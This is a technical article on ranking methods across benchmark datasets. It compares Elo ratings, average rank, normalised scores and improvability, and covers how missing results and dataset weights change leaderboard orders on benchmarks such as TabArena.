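| 569 | 96% | 49 |

A method with a 100-point lead therefore wins on about 33 datasets and loses on about 18, or roughly a third. The first row shows the gap between TabArena's top two entries, RealMLP at 1569 and TabM at 1552, both tuned and ensembled. The last row shows RealMLP's lead over the default random forest. Like ranks, Elo ratings don't depend on the size of the differences in error.

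### Elo-based predictive power

Gosiewska and colleagues proposed rating models this way before TabArena existed. Their score, Elo-based predictive power (EPP), is the Bradley–Terry strength without the conversion to Elo points. They fit it with a logistic regression that predicts whether the first model wins a match. Each match is one observation, coded +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, and the fitted coefficients are the scores.

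They applied EPP to two benchmarks. One, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, is much like TabArena and compares 16 image models on 19 tasks. The top two models have almost the same mean accuracy. Their EPP scores are 3.41 and 3.16, so the first should have a 56% chance of doing better on a new task. The gap is equivalent to 43 Elo points.

On the other benchmark, which consists of tabular datasets, each model gets a separate score on each dataset, and the rounds are random splits of that dataset into training and test data. The benchmark covers five learning algorithms with 400 random settings each, run on 20 splits of each of 30 datasets, which gave 1.2 million AUC values and 60,000 EPP scores. On one dataset, a nearest-neighbour model had a mean AUC of 0.816 and a regularised linear model 0.812, but the EPP scores imply that the linear model wins 83% of their matches. Presumably the linear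 model does very badly on a few splits, which lowers its mean but makes it lose only a few matches.

Gosiewska and colleagues also claim that EPP scores are comparable between datasets, since a score of zero always means an average model. On two of the datasets, the best model's mean AUC was about 0.002 above the runner-up's, but the implied chance that it beats the runner-up was about 77% on one and 53% on the other. This difference is real, but it shows how reliable the lead is, and a lead of 0.002 may not be useful even if it appears on nearly every split.

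The comparison also depends on the pool of models. It makes sense here because the same 2,000 models compete on every dataset, so the average is always taken over the same group. A score of 1 would mean something different in a pool of strong models than in a pool of weak ones.

One advantage of EPP over a mean is that its fit can be tested. Gosiewska and colleagues compared the winning probabilities implied by the scores with the observed ones. The fit was significantly worse than a perfect one in 21 of 33 tournaments.

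### Does the model hold in real data?

Tang and colleagues ran a larger test on eight collections of real contests. Six come from chess, Go, Scrabble, tennis, the board game Renju and the video game StarCraft. The seventh has match results between types of deck in the card game Hearthstone. The eighth has 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two language models' answers. Erickson and colleagues modelled TabArena's ratings on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard.

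The test splits the games at random into two halves and estimates every player's rating from the first half. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the second half twice, once without and once with the first-half ratings as additional inputs. If the model is right, the additional inputs can improve the fit only by chance, because the fitted strengths already contain all the relevant information.

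They helped significantly on six of the collections, but not on the Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena data. For those two, Tang and colleagues used inputs that can pick up cyclic patterns, and these did help. The weakest result was for Chatbot Arena, with a p-value of 0.001. Running a second test after the first failed weakens this evidence a little, but not enough to overturn it. Such tests can also detect very small departures when there are millions of games, as in chess and Go, so a rejection alone does not show that the ratings are bad.

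For this reason the second experiment matters more. Tang and colleagues went through each collection in order, let several rating systems predict every game from the earlier ones, and recorded the average loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual result. Tossing a coin gives a loss of 0.693. Besides plain Elo, they tested vector ratings, which give each player eight numbers instead of one, and pairwise shares, which simply use the past results between the same two players. The results were:

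| Collection | Games per player | Elo | Vector ratings | Pairwise shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

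Elo does clearly better than the vector ratings on four of the six sparse collections, although its underlying model is wrong. It does worse than them on Go, and worse by 0.0004 on chess. TrueSkill, which also gives each player one rating but tracks how uncertain that rating is, does better than both Elo and the vector ratings on these two games.

Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing the loss into two parts: the misfit, which is the loss that the best possible ratings of a given kind would still have, and the extra loss from learning the ratings from limited data. Vector ratings have less misfit but many more numbers to learn, and with a few dozen games per player the increase in learning loss is larger than the reduction in misfit. In their experiments, the reduction in misfit tended to become the larger of the two once there were more than about 1,000 games per player.

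Benchmark tables are dense. Most pairs of chess players never meet, but every two methods on TabArena are compared on all 51 datasets. TabArena has 48,246 matches, or about 1,100 per entry, which is just above that threshold, and the anomaly-detection study by Choi and colleagues has almost 12,000. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that richer models could do better on such data. In their two naturally dense collections, vector ratings and pairwise shares beat Elo on Hearthstone but not on Chatbot Arena, because even the best vector ratings would fit the Chatbot Arena votes hardly better than single ratings. Dense data makes it practical to fit a richer model, but the model helps only if the results contain patterns that single ratings miss.

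The number of matches also overstates how much evidence a benchmark provides. Each chess game is a separate event, whereas TabArena's 946 matches on one dataset all come from the same 44 errors, one per method. If one method beats a second on that dataset, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. With 51 datasets, any two methods meet only 51 times, which also affects the uncertainty of the ratings.

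This gives a leaderboard reader two estimates of the chance that B beats A on a sixth dataset: 22% from the ratings and 40% from their five matches. The ratings use all the results but assume a pattern that B does not follow, while the 40% assumes no such pattern but is based on only five matches. Either estimate could be closer with five datasets, but the observed share would clearly be the better guide with several hundred.

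### Cyclic wins and ratings with several numbers

The model fails most visibly when wins form a cycle. Suppose methods X, Y and Z finish in the order X, Y, Z on one dataset, Y, Z, X on a second and Z, X, Y on a third. X beats Y on two of the three datasets, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Each method wins half its matches, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings imply an even split between any two methods, but in each pair one method beats the other 2 to 1.

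Vector ratings can represent this. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one such scheme in 2018, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. In the simplest version that Tang and colleagues describe, each method has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that i beats j are

x(i) × y(j) − x(j) × y(i)

If every y equals 1, this becomes x(i) − x(j), the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The formula can represent the cycle if x and y are coordinates that place X, Y and Z at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. It then gives the same positive value for X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X. If the corners are 0.89 from the origin, each of these wins has a probability of two-thirds, as in the data.

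Vector ratings can predict who will win a particular match, but points in a plane have no first, second and third place, so making a leaderboard means reducing each point to a single number again. Hamilton and colleagues instead split the log-odds of all pairs into a part that single ratings can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, and use the split to measure how far a set of results departs from the model. The remainder can be nonzero even without a complete cycle like the one above. In the five-method example, pairwise majority gives a clear order (A, C, D, E, B), but the odds still fail to multiply as the ratings require.

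Hamilton and colleagues also proved that when there is such a remainder, the ratings depend on which methods are matched against each other. In the three-method cycle, if the matches between X and Z are missing, X is 120 points above Y and Y is 120 above Z, so X comes first and Z last, although Z would beat X on two datasets out of three. If the matches between Y and Z are missing instead, Z comes first and Y last.

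Tang and colleagues show that uneven schedules can distort Elo ratings even without cycles. They constructed five players in a clear order, with the second beating the third 60% of the time. In their schedule, these two never meet. The second player faces the fourth and the strongest, who beats nearly everyone, while the third faces only the weakest. The fitted ratings put the third player about 645 Elo points above the second. More games on the same schedule would not help, because the schedule causes the error.

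A complete results table avoids this problem because every pair of methods is compared equally often. Empty cells bring it back, because a method that ran on only some datasets can be compared with others only on those datasets. Erickson and colleagues fill TabArena's empty cells to keep the number of comparisons equal across pairs.

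## When Elo and average rank must give the same order

In the five-method example, the fitted ratings put the methods in the same order as their numbers of wins. If every method has a result on every dataset, fitted Elo ratings and average ranks always give the same order, including ties.

### The proof

At the best fit, each method's expected number of wins equals its actual number. On a complete table, every pair of methods meets once on each of the N datasets, so this condition becomes

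wins(i) = N × [sum over all j except i of P(i beats j)]

The sum leaves out method i itself, so the list of opponents differs slightly from method to method. To remove this difference, let every method also play itself once per dataset. Its expected score against itself is 0.5, which adds N/2 to both sides:

wins(i) + N/2 = N × [sum over all j of 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))]

The sum now runs over the same ratings for every method. The right-hand side is therefore one function F, evaluated at the method's own rating:

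F(R) = N × [sum over all j of 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R)/400))]

Every term in the sum grows as R grows, so F is increasing. If method i has more wins than method k, then F(R(i)) > F(R(k)), so R(i) > R(k). Methods with equal wins have equal ratings. Average rank also depends only on the number of wins, by the identity between average rank and win rate, so the two orders are the same.

The example confirms this. A, with a rating of 1249, has expected scores of 0.5 against itself, 0.64 against C, 0.78 against B, 0.78 against D and 0.81 against E. These add up to about 3.5, or 17.5 over the five datasets, which is A's 15 wins plus 2.5.

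On a complete table every method faces the same opponents equally often, so only the total number of wins affects the order. B and D have the same number of wins and therefore the same rating, even though B beat A, the strongest method, on two datasets and D beat A on only one. This may surprise readers who know Elo from chess, where beating a strong player earns more points than beating a weak one.

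Giving each method Newman's extra win and loss against an average opponent doesn't change the result, because this adds 1 to every method's wins and the same increasing function to F.

### Two published leaderboards

In Erickson and colleagues' table of the June 2025 TabArena leaderboard, the average rank of the 38 highest-rated entries never improves as the Elo rating falls. It worsens from 8.5 for RealMLP, rated 1569, to 34.0 for default extra trees, a relative of the random forest, rated 970. Only tuned RealMLP and default TabM share an average rank, 17.8, and their ratings differ by one point.

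By October 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 99 entries. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists them all alongside its own foundation model, and again no entry has a better average rank than an entry with a higher rating. The closest pair near the top is TabFM and Causilo, two foundation models with ratings of 1781.0 and 1780.3. Both have an average rank of 12.3, but TabFM's win rate is 0.885 and Causilo's is 0.884.

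Agreement between Elo and average rank is therefore not evidence that a result is robust. Cheng and colleagues take TabAbax's rank of 12th on TabArena's classification datasets by all five of the leaderboard's metrics as a sign that its position is stable. But two of those metrics are Elo and average rank, which had to give it the same rank.

The proof applies only when both calculations use the same table of results. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 94 biomedical datasets and reports the best mean rank, 8.01, for TabICLv2 but the highest Elo rating for RealTabPFNv2.5. The two calculations use different tables. The mean ranks compare 21 models with one score each, while the ratings treat the default and tuned versions of a model as separate entries, for a total of 40.

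### What the ratings add

Ratings stretch the scale at both ends. The October 2026 leaderboard shows how many Elo points one place in average rank is worth in different parts of the table:

| Entries compared | Average ranks | Elo ratings | Points per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular and Kumo-Tabular-Medium (foundation models) | 6.2 and 7.9 | 1957 and 1898 | 35 |
| Tuned XGBoost and default ModernNCA | 46.3 and 56.4 | 1336 and 1242 | 9 |
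| Default linear model and default k-nearest neighbours | 87.9 and 95.5 | 861 and 631 | 30 |

The reason is the shape of F. A method that wins nearly all its matches can't raise its expected wins by much, so it takes many rating points to account for each additional win. Likewise, if a method loses nearly all its matches, its rating must fall by many points to account for each additional loss. In the middle, where most opponents have similar ratings, changing a method's rating by a few points changes many of its expected scores.

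Elo also adds an estimate of the chance that one method beats another, which can be as far off on a real leaderboard as it was for A and B. TabAbax is rated 1676, and TabICLv2, the model on which Cheng and colleagues built it, is rated 1561. The 115-point gap implies that TabAbax wins on 66% of the 51 datasets, or about 34, but it wins on 78%, or about 40. A likely explanation is that the two models do well and badly on the same datasets, so a small improvement is enough to win most of their matches. The same improvement changes fewer results against the rest of the pool.

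TabArena's overall average rank is the mean of its classification and regression averages, weighted by their 38 and 13 datasets. Elo ratings can't be combined this way, because each board has its own F. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests another foundation model on three benchmarks, therefore recomputes the overall ratings from the pooled results instead of averaging the classification and regression ratings.

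### Missing results

The proof fails when results are missing and researchers drop the affected matches, because methods then no longer face the same opponents equally often. F becomes a different function for each method, so more wins, or a larger share of wins, no longer guarantee a higher rating.

If B had run only on D1 and D2, it would have won all eight of its matches and its fitted rating would be infinite, even though it is tied for third place on the complete table. Its average rank over those two datasets would be just as misleading, because it would be 1.0, the best possible.

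Elo and average rank can also disagree. If C had instead run only on D1, where it is third, and D3, where it is first, its average rank would be 2.0. A's would also be 2.0, since A is second on every dataset whether or not C takes part. But the fitted Elo ratings would put C about 60 points ahead of A. Average rank treats second place among four methods the same as second place among five, whereas the ratings depend on the number of opponents beaten. Both schemes would overrate C, which is third on each of the three omitted datasets and 98 points behind A on the complete table.

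Missing results are common on leaderboards that collect scores from elsewhere. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, rates 288 language models on 452 public benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports, outside evaluators and community leaderboards. A model with no score on a benchmark plays no matches there, which Hudson says neither rewards nor penalises the absence. That is true if scores are missing at random, but a developer who publishes scores only for the benchmarks on which a model does well puts that model in B's position. Hudson warns that developers' own results may be selective.

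### Filling the gaps

Imputation makes the table complete, so Elo and average rank agree again. But the order they agree on now depends on the error that fills the gaps. Suppose again that B has results only on D1 and D2, and that its missing errors come from one of the other methods:

| Source of B's errors on D3 to D5 | B's average rank | A's average rank | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 2.3 | B |
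| C | 2.1 | 2.2 | B |
| D | 2.3 | 2.2 | A |
| E | 2.5 | 2.2 | A |
| An error worse than every other method's | 3.4 | 2.0 | A |

Although E is the weakest method, filling the gaps with its errors improves B's average rank from 3.4 to 2.5 and moves B from a tie for third into second place. B's Elo rating rises from 1031 to about 1218, with E still at 1000. Most of the improvement comes from D5, the only dataset E wins, where B now ties for first. A therefore drops from second to third on D5, although its results haven't changed.

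TabArena fills in a model's missing results with those of the default random forest, which can greatly lower the ranking of a model that can't run on every dataset. In October 2026, the foundation model FTFM ranks 11th of 99 on TabArena's classification datasets but 20th overall. On the regression datasets, its rating of 1000 and average rank of 76.3 are exactly those of the default random forest, so it evidently has no regression results of its own. Its average rank is 16.5 over the 38 classification datasets and 76.3 over the 13 regression datasets, which gives an overall average of 31.7.

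Five other entries have the same rating and average rank on regression as FTFM, so seven rows of the table, including the random forest's own, hold the forest's errors. A method that beats the forest on a regression dataset wins seven matches, and one that loses to it, even narrowly, loses seven. Imputation therefore also makes every other method's comparison with the forest count several times.

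The alternative to filling in missing scores is to drop the datasets on which any method failed. In a study by Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues, some runs timed out, crashed or ran out of memory, and RealTabPFNv2.5 completed only 84 of the 94 datasets. For their main ratings, they gave each missing entry the default random forest's score. They then repeated the fit on the 79 datasets with complete results. The same nine models ranked highest, and the first two kept their places.

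This is reassuring about the choice of imputation, but the smaller set has its own bias. The foundation models failed more often on large datasets with many columns, so dropping the failures removes some of the problems that are hardest for those models.

### Ratings updated one match at a time

Some leaderboards update Elo ratings one result at a time, as in chess, instead of fitting all results at once. These ratings depend on the order of the datasets, so they can disagree with average rank even when every method has a result on every dataset.

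Suppose all five methods in the example start with equal ratings, K is 32, and the ratings change once per dataset. If the datasets are processed from D1 to D5, B finishes last, roughly 80 points behind E, because its three last places come after its two wins and outweigh them. In the reverse order, B finishes third, more than 100 points ahead of E. B's average rank of 3.4 is slightly better than E's 3.6 in both cases.

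Going through the results many times doesn't remove the problem. In the matches between A and B alone, A wins three and B wins two, which gives a fitted gap of 70 points. With K = 32, A ends up 110 points ahead after 20 passes from D1 to D5, but only 30 points ahead after 20 passes in the reverse order. Another pass would hardly change either number, but within each pass the gap still moves between 30 and 110 points, so the final rating depends on where the pass stops.

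This matters for Hudson's procedure, which starts every model at 1500 and makes 20 passes over all the matches. Hudson treats the ratings as converged because they barely change between passes by then, but the example above shows that they can still depend on the order of the matches. The effect is probably small here, because Hudson multiplies K = 32 by a weight for each benchmark, and the weights can be very low. In one of Hudson's examples the weight is 0.054, which makes K about 1.7. With that K, the two orders in the example above differ by less than 2 points after 20 passes, although A's lead is then only about 27 points, compared with the fitted 70.

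A smaller K or an average over many random orders reduces the dependence on order, and fitting all results at once removes it.

### Matches per split and unequal weights

Benchmarks can also differ in how they count matches. TabArena counts one match per pair of methods on each dataset. If it counted one match per split instead, a dataset with 30 splits would have more than three times the weight of one with 9.

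Suppose D1 and D2 are small datasets with 30 splits each, the other three have 9 splits each, and every split gives the same order as its whole dataset. B then wins on 60 of the 87 splits, and its average rank over splits is 2.24, second to A's 2.0. Fitted Elo ratings give the same order as the average rank over splits, because every pair of methods is still compared equally often. The average rank over datasets gives a different order, with B tied for third.

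If every method has a result on every dataset and the fit gives each dataset's matches a weight, the ratings give the same order as an average rank with those weights. Each method's weighted wins still equal its weighted expected wins, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Hudson's weights are the product of three factors: how much the ten best recent models differ on the benchmark, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark on which the best models all score nearly the same therefore has almost no influence. Hudson also rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a 400-point gap no longer has its usual meaning.

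To check how much the weights matter, Hudson compared the rankings produced by the full formula, equal weights and two simpler formulas in four areas of banking work. The lowest rank correlation between any two of these rankings was about 0.91, between equal weights and the full formula.

Two rankings with a correlation this high can still differ near the top. In the IT management ranking, using only the first factor swaps the first two models and moves the eighth to twelfth place, so someone looking for the best model would choose a different one.

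## Scores normalised between the best and the median method

Average ranks and Elo ratings use only the order of the methods on each dataset. A normalised score also uses the size of the gaps between them. To make these gaps comparable across datasets, it rescales the results on each dataset so that the best method scores 1 and the median method scores 0.

### The formula and its origin

For method m on dataset d,

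score(m, d) = max(0, (median(d) − err(m, d)) / (median(d) − best(d)))

Normalisation rescales the methods' errors on each dataset linearly, so that the lowest error becomes 1 and the median error becomes 0. A method's normalised score is the average of its rescaled values over all datasets, so higher is better.

On D1 of the example, the errors from lowest to highest are 0.10 for B, 0.18 for A, 0.20 for C, 0.22 for D and 0.30 for E. The median is 0.20, which is 0.10 above the best. A is 0.02 below the median, so it scores 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. D and E would get −0.2 and −1, but the formula raises both to 0. The full table is:

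| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

B is now first, although its Elo rating is 218 points below A's. B wins D1 and D2 by so much that A gets only 0.2 on each, and B's three last places count against it no more than three third places would have. The unit of D5 no longer matters, because changing the unit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

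The formula comes from *TabRepo* (Salinas and Erickson, 2023), a collection of results for 1,310 model configurations on 200 tabular datasets. Salinas and Erickson used a normalised error, which is 0 for the best method and 1 for the median method and any worse method. The score above is one minus this error. They computed the normalised error separately for each of three splits per dataset, while Erickson and colleagues average each method's error over the splits before normalising.

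Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, adapted the "distance to the minimum", which rescales the scores on each dataset between those of the best and worst models. They objected that the worst scores come from outlying models and are a poor measure of how hard a dataset is. For regression they therefore set the zero at the median score and raised negative scores to 0, as Salinas and Erickson later did for all tasks. For classification they used the 10% quantile instead of the median.

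A method scores 1 overall only if it is the best on every dataset, so even a clear leader usually scores well below 1. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on 77 datasets of Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light. The best model on the regression tasks, TabPFN v2.5, scored about 0.8.

### Below the median, everything counts the same

B's error on D3 is 0.30 and the median is 0.21, so B scores 0. It would also score 0 with an error of 0.22 or 0.50.

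Without the max in the formula, the scores would be 0.38 for A, 0.20 for C, −0.14 for D, −0.24 for E and −2.30 for B. Each of B's last places would then count −4.5, so one failure would cancel four and a half wins. Salinas and Erickson often saw very high losses in regression, where models overfit or run into numerical problems. They set the zero point at the median because a single such loss would otherwise push the scores of all the other methods close together near the top of the scale.

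Ignoring failures suits a reader who will try several methods and keep the best one, but it hides the main risk from a reader who wants a safe default. The formula also gives at least half the methods a score of 0 on every dataset. With TabArena's 44 entries, that is at least 22 zeros per dataset, so the scheme can't distinguish a method that usually ranks 24th from one that usually ranks 40th. It is also lenient about missing results. TabArena fills them with the errors of the default random forest, which is usually below the median. A model that could not run therefore gets about the same score as one that ran and finished slightly below the median, but its average rank would be much worse.

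With only three methods, the normalised score doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between them. On each dataset the best method gets 1, and the median and the worst both get 0, so a method's overall score is the share of datasets on which it comes first. If the example included only A, B and C, A would win D4 and D5, B would win D1 and D2, and C would win D3. Their scores would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, whatever the winning margins. Many papers compare a new method with only two or three others, and in such papers a normalised score adds little to a count of wins.

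Salinas and Erickson report both normalised error and average rank, which sometimes order methods differently. FLAML, a program that selects and tunes models automatically, has a lower normalised error than tuned and ensembled CatBoost (0.513 against 0.524), but its average rank is 50 places worse (317.8 against 267.3 in a pool of more than 1,300). One possible explanation is that FLAML sometimes does very badly, since falling further below the median worsens a method's average rank but not its normalised error.

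### When the best and the median nearly coincide

The normalised score divides by the gap in error between the median and the best method, so the same reduction in error raises the score more on datasets where the gap is smaller. On D1 the gap is 0.10, so lowering the error by 0.01 adds 0.1 points to the score of any method that is better than the median. On D3 the gap is 0.02, so the same reduction adds 0.5 points.

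Magnifying small gaps can be sensible, because a small lead may be hard to achieve on a dataset where all the methods are close. But the rule does this however small the gaps are. Suppose the five methods had errors of 0.1000, 0.1001, 0.1002, 0.1003 and 0.1004 on a sixth dataset. They would score 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. This dataset would have as much influence on the leaderboard as D1, where the gap between best and median is 500 times as large, even though a different random split might reverse the order of the five methods.

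If the best and the median are equal, the formula divides by zero. Salinas and Erickson prevent this by never letting the denominator fall below 0.00001. With this minimum, the error and the score can give different results, so anyone who reimplements the scheme has to choose between them. Suppose three of five methods reach a perfect AUC and two do not. In the error version, the three have a distance of 0 from the best and get the best possible value, while the other two get the worst. In the score version, the three have a distance of 0 from the median, so all five methods get 0 and the dataset has no effect.

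Koddenbrock and colleagues count a dataset as a draw if no model has learned anything from it. For regression, a model counts as having learned something if its R-squared exceeds 0.05. For classification, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) must be more than 0.05 above the score from always guessing the most common class. This rule removes meaningless gaps between methods on datasets that contain only noise, but not on datasets where every good method reaches the same ceiling.

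An experiment by Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, suggests that the shape of the score matters in practice. To find small sets of settings that work well on new datasets, they built each set from 4,000 candidates, adding one setting at a time based on results on 3,000 artificial datasets, and then tested the finished set on 1,000 others. At each step, one version added the setting that most reduced the average normalised error. Another added the setting that improved on the current set, by any amount, on the most datasets. They repeated the comparison 200 times for three kinds of model and three set sizes.

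Counting improvements gave better sets in all nine cases, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points of win rate. Chistyakov and colleagues conclude that normalised errors lead to the wrong selections even though they remove differences in scale. However, the test favours counting because they also judged the finished sets by win rate, against random sets of the same size. A test based on the size of the errors might have given a different result.

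### Other reference points

Other fields and benchmarks use at least three alternatives to setting 0 at the median method and 1 at the best.

**The worst and the best method.** The score is

(worst − err) / (worst − best)

If the worst method scores 0 instead of the median method, no score can be negative, so the formula doesn't need to clip scores at zero. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses this version to compare ten language models that write code for four Kaggle contests, each with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. One bad method can make all the others look alike. In a contest about bank customers, the best model reached an AUC of 0.928 within 20 minutes and one of the weakest reached 0.813, so any model with an AUC of 0.920 would score at least 0.93. Small differences can also look large when all the methods perform similarly. In another contest, the best error was 0.05619 and many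 models were within a few ten-thousandths of it. If the worst model there had an error of 0.0565, a model with 0.0563 would score only 0.65, although it is practically as good as the best.

Pinchuk then takes each model's highest score over the three time limits. The scores are on different scales, because each time limit has its own best and worst model. In the bank contest, MiniMax-M2.1 gets 1 because it led after 4 minutes with an AUC of 0.9267, and GPT OSS 120B also gets 1 for an AUC of 0.9280 after 20 minutes.

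Koddenbrock and colleagues rescale errors between best and worst before computing Elo ratings, so that every dataset contributes equally. The rescaling does not affect the ratings, because it never changes which of two methods has the lower error.

**A baseline and the best method.** The score is

(baseline − err) / (baseline − best)

*AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of programs that choose, tune and combine models automatically, uses a random forest as the baseline and keeps negative values. A score below 0 therefore means that the program did worse than a standard method anyone can run. The benchmark also shows the scores as box plots instead of reducing them to one average. On the regression tasks with a one-hour limit, a fast version of AutoGluon and a version of MLJAR had very similar average ranks. AutoGluon had the lower median score but beat the random forest much more consistently. The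 median formula sets negative scores to 0, which would have hidden part of this difference.

This normalisation fails if the baseline is itself the best method. According to *An Open Source AutoML Benchmark* (2019), the paper on the earlier version of the same project, no program beat a random forest within four hours on some datasets. If the forest counts as one of the methods, the formula divides by zero. If it doesn't, the denominator is negative and worse programs get higher scores. With a forest error of 0.10 and program errors of 0.12 and 0.14, the better program would score 1 and the worse one 2.

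A baseline that learns nothing avoids this problem on any dataset where at least one method works. One such baseline is a constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every row, for example the average price. *AMLB* uses a constant predictor only to fill in missing results, as a deliberately harsh penalty for programs that crash. R-squared, the measure that Pavão suggests for regression, is already a normalised score with two fixed reference points, 0 for a predictor that always gives the mean and 1 for a perfect one.

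**Random and human play.** Reinforcement-learning researchers who test programs on Atari video games also use two fixed points:

(score − random) / (human − random)

Here score is the program's points in the game, random is the points from pressing random buttons, and human is an average human player's points. The normalised score can exceed 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. That game alone adds more than 0.9 to a program's mean over 55 games, while human-level play on all 55 would give a mean of 1.

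The next table applies these scales to the example. A constant predictor has an error of 0.5 on D1 to D4, because it orders pairs no better than chance. Its error on D5 is assumed to be 400.

| Method | Median 0, best 1 | Worst 0, best 1 | Constant 0, best 1 | Constant 0, perfect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.380 | 0.785 | 0.898 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.753 | 0.530 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.727 | 0.868 | 0.575 |
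| D | 0.200 | 0.589 | 0.799 | 0.522 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.571 | 0.801 | 0.521 |

B falls from first place to last when a score of 0 means the worst method instead of the median one. B gets 0.40 on both scales, but the other methods now get credit for finishing third or fourth. If 0 means a constant predictor, B also gets some credit for its bad results but stays last. It rises to third if a score of 1 means a perfect method, because its low errors on D1 and D2 then count in full.

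Only the scores in the last column do not depend on which methods are compared. In the other three columns, adding a method can change the best, worst or median error, and therefore every method's score. With fixed points, however, a perfect score may be out of reach. If house prices depend partly on things missing from the data, no method can get near 1, and all the methods may get similar scores in the middle of the scale. Datasets on which the methods differ a lot then dominate the average again.

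### Improvability and improvement over a baseline

Erickson and colleagues introduced a measure that needs only one reference point, the best method:

improvability = (err − best) / err × 100%

It answers the question of how much of its error a method would lose if it matched the best method on that dataset. A has an error of 0.18 on D1, where the best is 0.10, so its improvability there is 0.08/0.18 = 44%. Averaged over the five datasets, the values are:

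| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.4% | 44.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| D | 54.5% | 66.7% | 9.5% | 0% | 13.6% | 28.9% |
| E | 66.7% | 54.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 29.7% |

Lower is better, so A is first again, just ahead of B.

Improvability avoids two of the problems above. If all methods are nearly equal on a dataset, they all get values near 0, and the dataset hardly affects the order. In Pinchuk's contest with the clustered errors, a model with an error of 0.0565 would have an improvability of 0.5%. Improvability also penalises a method for failing on a dataset. If B's error on D5 rose to 30,000, its improvability there would go from 36.7% to 99.4% and its average to 34.5%, putting it last.

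But the penalty for failure levels off. An error twice as large as the best gives an improvability of 50%, one ten times as large gives 90%, and one a hundred times as large gives 99%. The evaluma tutorial has an example where this changes the winner. Two specialist models each have an accuracy of 0.96 on three datasets and 0.55 on the other three. A steady model is second everywhere, with 0.93 on three datasets and 0.80 on the other three. The steady model has the best mean accuracy and the best Elo rating, but its improvability is 61%, against 46% for the specialists. Where one specialist fails, 91% of its error is avoidable, only 11 percentage points more than for the steady model. Where that specialist is best, none of its error is avoidable, compared with 43% for the steady model.

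The measure is also sensitive to small differences when errors are tiny. If the best method has a perfect AUC, any method with a lower AUC has an improvability of 100%, even if its AUC is 0.9999. The average can therefore depend heavily on a few easy datasets.

Koddenbrock and colleagues use improvability to compare whole fields. Their best model has an improvability of 19.0%, the next two have 26.6% and 30.5%, and all others are above 40%, while the top models on TabArena have 5% to 9%. They conclude that methods for Raman spectra have much more room to improve. This may well be true, but improvability measures distance from the best method in the pool, not from the lowest possible error. Their pool includes an ensemble of many models that often has the lowest error. The datasets are also small, with a median of 235 spectra, so the best result on each is partly due to luck. That raises the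 methods' improvability even if no better method exists.

A related measure compares each method with one fixed baseline instead of the best method:

improvement = (baseline − err) / baseline × 100%

Chistyakov and colleagues report the median improvement over a tuned neural network in addition to Elo ratings. Improvement over a baseline is easy to interpret if readers already use that baseline, and adding a method to the comparison does not change it. With C as the baseline, the mean improvements in the example are 4.9% for A, −8.7% for B, −13.2% for D and −14.2% for E.

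A method can reduce the baseline's error by at most 100%, but it can increase it by any amount. If a method halves the error on one dataset and doubles it on another, the improvements are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. Where higher scores are better, the imbalance is reversed. Researchers using Procgen, a set of 16 video games, often divide each method's score by that of PPO, a standard algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few of these ratios are very large, so a small number of games largely determines the mean. They recommend instead rescaling between each game's estimated lowest and highest possible scores.

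### Mean, median and interquartile mean

After rescaling, someone still has to combine the datasets into one number. Most leaderboards use the mean. The normalised scores in the example show what happens with two alternatives:

| Method | Mean | Median | Mean without best and worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| C, D and E | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

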